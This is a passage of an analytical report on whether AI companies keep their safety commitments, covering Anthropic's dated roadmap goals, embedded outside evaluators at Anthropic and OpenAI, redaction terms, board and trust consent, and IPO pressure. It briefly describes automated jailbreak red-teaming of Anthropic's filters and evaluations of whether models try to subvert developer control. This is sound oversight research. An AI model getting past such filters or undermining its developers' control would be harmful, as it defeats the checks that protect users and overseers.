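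Astra does better, because OpenAI had defined the Critical level more than a year before declaring that the model had reached it, and did not change the definition in between. Whether OpenAI's partial halt was enough is still debatable. Anthropic's declaration about automated research also passes, since the version in force six months earlier was easier to meet than the one it used.

xAI's coding model came too early for the test, because xAI had published its honesty rule only about a week before the launch. The company broke the rule anyway.

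The test can't detect a company that removes a commitment far enough in advance. Anthropic removed its pause commitment before any model required a pause, so every later model passes the test. A company could also claim a perfect record by following a dozen easy rules, so it matters how much each rule would have required the company to give up.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives outsiders a list of tasks with deadlines, which most frameworks lack. By April 2026 the company had launched two ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on data retention. It has since reported on the other goals, and comparing its October and May lists shows what changed.

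| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", but without matching physical security |
| Proof that outputs come from a particular set of model weights | September 2026 | Prototype built; project renamed |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic declared it fulfilled on 8 July |
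| Training and testing in line with Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly carried out, then retired |
| Internal jailbreak finding that matches the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; two areas added |
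| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Newly added |
| Policy proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Newly added |

The jailbreak goal is the strongest result. Anthropic built an automated system for attacking its own filters and compared it with the outsiders who took part in its bug bounty between April and September. The test used eight questions from the bounty on each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

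The goal was hard enough that Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it, and the company finished almost three months early. But Anthropic designed the test and graded the result itself. The original goal covered filters for chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes used only the biological ones. Eight questions is also a small sample, and testing three generations of filters on them does not give 24 independent results. Anthropic has promised a fuller account, which outsiders will need in order to check the claim.

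The goal about Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, had a less clear outcome. Anthropic kept the document up to date and tested its models against it. It also began checking samples of its training data, but stopped doing so routinely after finding nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That decision was reasonable, and the company reported the finding behind it. However, it also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the deadline and did not call the result a failure.

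Anthropic postponed the secure research environment by four and a half months, saying it had moved staff to the broader security improvements because these would do more for safety. That may be true, but a company might also say this if the project were going badly. Anthropic had promised only to "strive to avoid" weakening goals that it could not carry out.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic says falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. This penalty works only if readers can recognise a failure. A company can avoid the penalty by choosing easy goals, marking its own work generously or retiring a goal after the deadline. It can also word a goal so that failure is impossible. For example, Anthropic will meet its January goal on the pace of AI development if it publishes a proposal or explains why it decided not to.

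The Roadmap is still better evidence than an undated promise. Anthropic keeps the original wording of its old goals and lists every change, including a corrected typing error, so outsiders can judge for themselves whether the goals were met. An independent evaluator could do this better by reaching a verdict on each goal before the company announces its own.

### Reviewers who can publish disagreement

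Outside reviewers used to test only nearly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Severe problems may occur while a company uses a model internally. The danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model, so an evaluator needs to see how the company works.

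In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, along with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, the company can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

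METR soon used its freedom to suggest that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the research threshold. It was also free to say that Anthropic had removed key evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see that the public case was incomplete, but they could not tell whether the missing evidence would have convinced them.

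METR was still among Anthropic's embedded evaluators at the end of the month. This matters because when a reviewer loses access after criticising a company, other reviewers learn to soften their criticism. But METR's disagreement was mild, since it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and a harsher finding would better test whether Anthropic keeps reviewers who criticise it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors.

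- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed to assess the company's monitoring as well.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests over six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
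- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to delay publication and to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't do this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

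Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz welcomed the work and the choice of assessors, but agreed the pilot fell short of the pledge.

Even small redactions can matter. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's testing of an open-weight model and discussed how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice to set clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds. METR had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, but OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The removal did not change METR's conclusions, though readers lost a rare view of how the paper had developed.

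A company can fake independent review by choosing friendly reviewers, giving them an unimportant question, or ending a pilot before its most dangerous model is ready. It can also leave the reviewers' conclusions intact but remove the supporting evidence. Payment can influence reviewers too, which METR tries to avoid by taking none for its assessments. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, provide access and free use of their models. The risk of losing that access could influence an evaluator that depends on it, even one that isn't paid.

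### Who must agree to a change

A promise should be harder to withdraw if someone outside management must consent. None of the four companies appears to require such consent. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. Under version 3.4, the board must act "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust can object to an amendment but cannot block it.

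The trust has firmer powers elsewhere in Anthropic's policy. It can require an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. A reviewing organisation may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. The trust must also approve any Risk Report in which Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar dangers.

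The trust's greatest power lies outside the policy. Sharma reports that Anthropic's proposed charter gives the trust the right to elect a majority of the board, with extra approval needed for one seat. If the trust strongly opposed an amendment, it could eventually replace the directors who voted for the change. Replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to defend a clause, and threatening to do it may be more effective than doing it.

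Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement in court, because an investor or group must have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and must keep that share throughout the case. The trustees, the company and the holder of a special founders' share have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

The trust also comments publicly on the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in an annual series, ends with about two pages from the trustees. Placing their comments there is a weakness, because the rest of the report is the company's account of its own achievements.

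A company can fake outside consent by giving the decision to a body that it appoints, informs and pays, so the best evidence that the body is independent is that it has refused the company something. Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice delayed models, which is some evidence of independence, although the committee was not vetoing a change to the framework. There is no public record of Anthropic's trust refusing an amendment or asking for an outside review.

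Anthropic could easily write a stronger rule. It could list a few promises, such as keeping its present safeguards against biological weapons, and change those promises only with the trust's approval and six months' notice. It would remain free to amend its testing methods at any time. This would meet Mowshowitz's request for promises that a company can change only through a slower procedure.

### Marked-up changes and published reasons

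The version list that Anthropic had posted by May 2026 offered redlines, which are copies with every edit marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 but not for version 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have marked almost every line and helped little. A table showing what, if anything, replaced each old promise would have been more useful.

Anthropic has since explained its amendments in its August 2026 Risk Report as well, in a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the two reworded thresholds. People who read about the risks but might never open a changelog can find the explanation there.

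Redlines and stated reasons make changes much easier to notice, but they are a poor guide to whether a promise will last. Of the four companies, Anthropic keeps the best records of its changes, but it also withdrew the most important promise. The redline for version 2.2 would have shown a reader one altered footnote, but not that a flagship model depended on it. A company can also mark every edit honestly and still describe a loosened rule as a clarification.

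### New leaders and new shareholders

A promise that depends on one person's convictions may not survive that person's departure. The four frameworks have not been tested in this way, because the same people still lead all four companies. The reported changes to the safety teams at Google and at OpenAI, which disputes the report, are less reassuring, because neither required amending a framework. A company can easily appear consistent by keeping the text of its framework while losing the people who carried it out.

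Anthropic has faced a different test since November 2026, when it sold shares to the public and gained investors who may care more about short-term profits than about its mission. It is a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social purpose as well as profit. But *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts think the company's filing leaves it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

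The early evidence is fairly good. Anthropic told investors before the sale that it had met its threshold for automated research, and it announced the six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. It does not appear to have weakened its policy around the listing. But a company can make a policy look durable by removing the demanding parts before the pressure arrives. Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment nine months before the listing, so the listing could not test that promise.

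Two weeks is also very little time. In January Anthropic must decide whether its safeguards have improved enough to release the delayed model, and for the first time it will make that decision with public shareholders waiting for the revenue.
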